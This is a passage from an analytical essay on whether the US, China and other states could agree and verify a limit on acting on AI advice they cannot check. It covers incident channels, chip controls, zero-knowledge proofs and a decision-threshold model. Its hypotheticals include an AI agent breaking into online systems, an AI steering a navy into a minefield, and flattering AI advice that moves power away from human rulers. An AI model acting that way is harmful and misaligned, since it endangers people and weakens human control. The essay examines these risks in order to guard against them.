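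The Pentagon demanded the right to decide for itself which lawful uses were acceptable, which doesn't prove that it wants weapons that no human controls. It could still require human approval under its own rules. But a supplier's contract is a weak way to impose the limit on a state, because the state can look for another supplier. A government that won't let an American company restrict its use of AI will probably be even less willing to let a foreign rival do so.

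### Calls to slow down, and a dialogue

Several AI developers asked for some kind of coordination in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. VOA reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

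Trump has resisted anything that might slow American companies. In late September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He sounded more flexible afterwards. According to Frudd, he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

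The US and Chinese governments have at least started to talk about AI. After a summit in Washington in September, both announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by the end of November, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

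Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session in November. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, had already suggested that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. His reasoning, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, is that America leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model, a narrow lead between hostile rivals also makes the leader least cautious.

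Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Such an agreement could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't limit which AI outputs either government may use.

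### Could anyone tell if a state broke the rule?

A state is more likely to keep an agreement if it can see that its rivals are keeping it too. States could use physical evidence to check whether rivals are following rules about chips and training runs. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, and the buildings that house them use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, and satellites could photograph the buildings.

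Even chip export controls have gaps. AsiaOne reports that in November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. But officials at least know which chips they are trying to control. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

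A government could break a rule about which AI outputs it may use and leave little evidence. Suppose an AI recommends a negotiating position, and a minister reads the recommendation, shreds it and presents the idea as her own. Satellite images would not reveal this, so rival states would have to find out how she reached her decision, which even a colleague in the next office might not know.

Weapons are only slightly easier to inspect. A software update might allow a drone that used to wait for a soldier's approval to attack without it. An inspector could examine the drone and its software before the update and find nothing wrong. Investigators might learn more from the drone's records after an attack, if its owner kept them and agreed to hand them over.

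A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Ammann mentions these proofs as one line of research that could let people check a certificate without seeing sensitive information. A state might use one to show a rival that the software controlling its missile defences meets an agreed specification, while keeping the software secret. The rival would still need to know that the proof is about the software actually installed.

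A state could prove that its declared system is safe without proving that it has no other system. It could show inspectors a certified adviser and take its real advice from a secret, uncertified one. Ruling this out is like proving that a program contains no hidden flaw, except that the inspectors would have to search a whole government.

Inspections could also do harm, because in the race model, knowing more about rivals' skill usually increases the danger. If inspectors sent to see how carefully a country checks its AI also learned that it was only a month behind, the leader might start to check its own AI less carefully. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Inspections are therefore more useful if they reveal a rival's precautions without revealing much about its progress.

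For these reasons, rival states would probably find it easier to agree on a substitute for the verification limit, perhaps a cap on the size of training runs or an outright ban on certain weapons. Each government would then have to apply the verification limit to itself.

### Why a state might keep the limit anyway

A state might keep to the limit because bad advice harms the country that follows it. In the race model, a disaster hurts every team equally, so this incentive is left out. But if an AI persuades a navy to send its ships into a minefield, the rival country loses nothing. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, made a similar point about developers, who may have to make their AI safe in some respects for it to work well.

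Suppose a navy can follow an AI's recommendation today or spend a week checking it. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is good, G the gain from acting at once if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Acting at once is worthwhile only if

p > L / (G + L)

If the loss from acting on wrong advice would be 19 times the gain from acting on right advice, the navy should act only if it is more than 95 per cent sure the advice is right. Rivalry lowers this threshold. It falls to about 90 per cent if a crisis doubles the gain from moving first, or if another country would bear half of the loss.

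The navy also has to estimate p. By the rule of thumb for sampling, it would need about 60 similar recommendations, all checked and all good, to be confident that fewer than 5 per cent are bad. It might get that many about fuel deliveries but not about fighting wars, since no navy has fought 60 similar ones. It could test the AI in war games without risking ships, but the AI might do worse against a real enemy who behaves in ways the games' designers didn't expect.

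A cautious government therefore has a selfish reason to refuse advice about rare and dangerous decisions that it can't check, whatever its rivals do. Bessent made a related argument about the Shenzhen understanding when he said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about a decision to start a war, which leaders can usually consider for days, but he is less likely to be right about shooting down a missile that will arrive in 40 seconds.

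Leaders also want to stay in charge. A ruler who follows advice he can't evaluate gives some of his power to the AI, or to whoever controls it. This gives Xi and Trump a reason to favour human control even if they distrust each other. That reason is less dependable when the advice is flattering, or when the ruler wrongly believes he understands it.

States have the most self-interested reason to keep to the limit when AI mistakes are quick and obvious. Liao expects deadly AI mistakes to recur until one catastrophic error makes everyone reconsider, and he wants governments to work out in advance how such errors could start or prolong a war. Mistakes that do their harm slowly may never cause such a shock. If an AI's economic advice brought a country five good years while making it dangerously dependent on one supplier, its government would have little reason to stop following the advice, and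 its rivals might well copy it.
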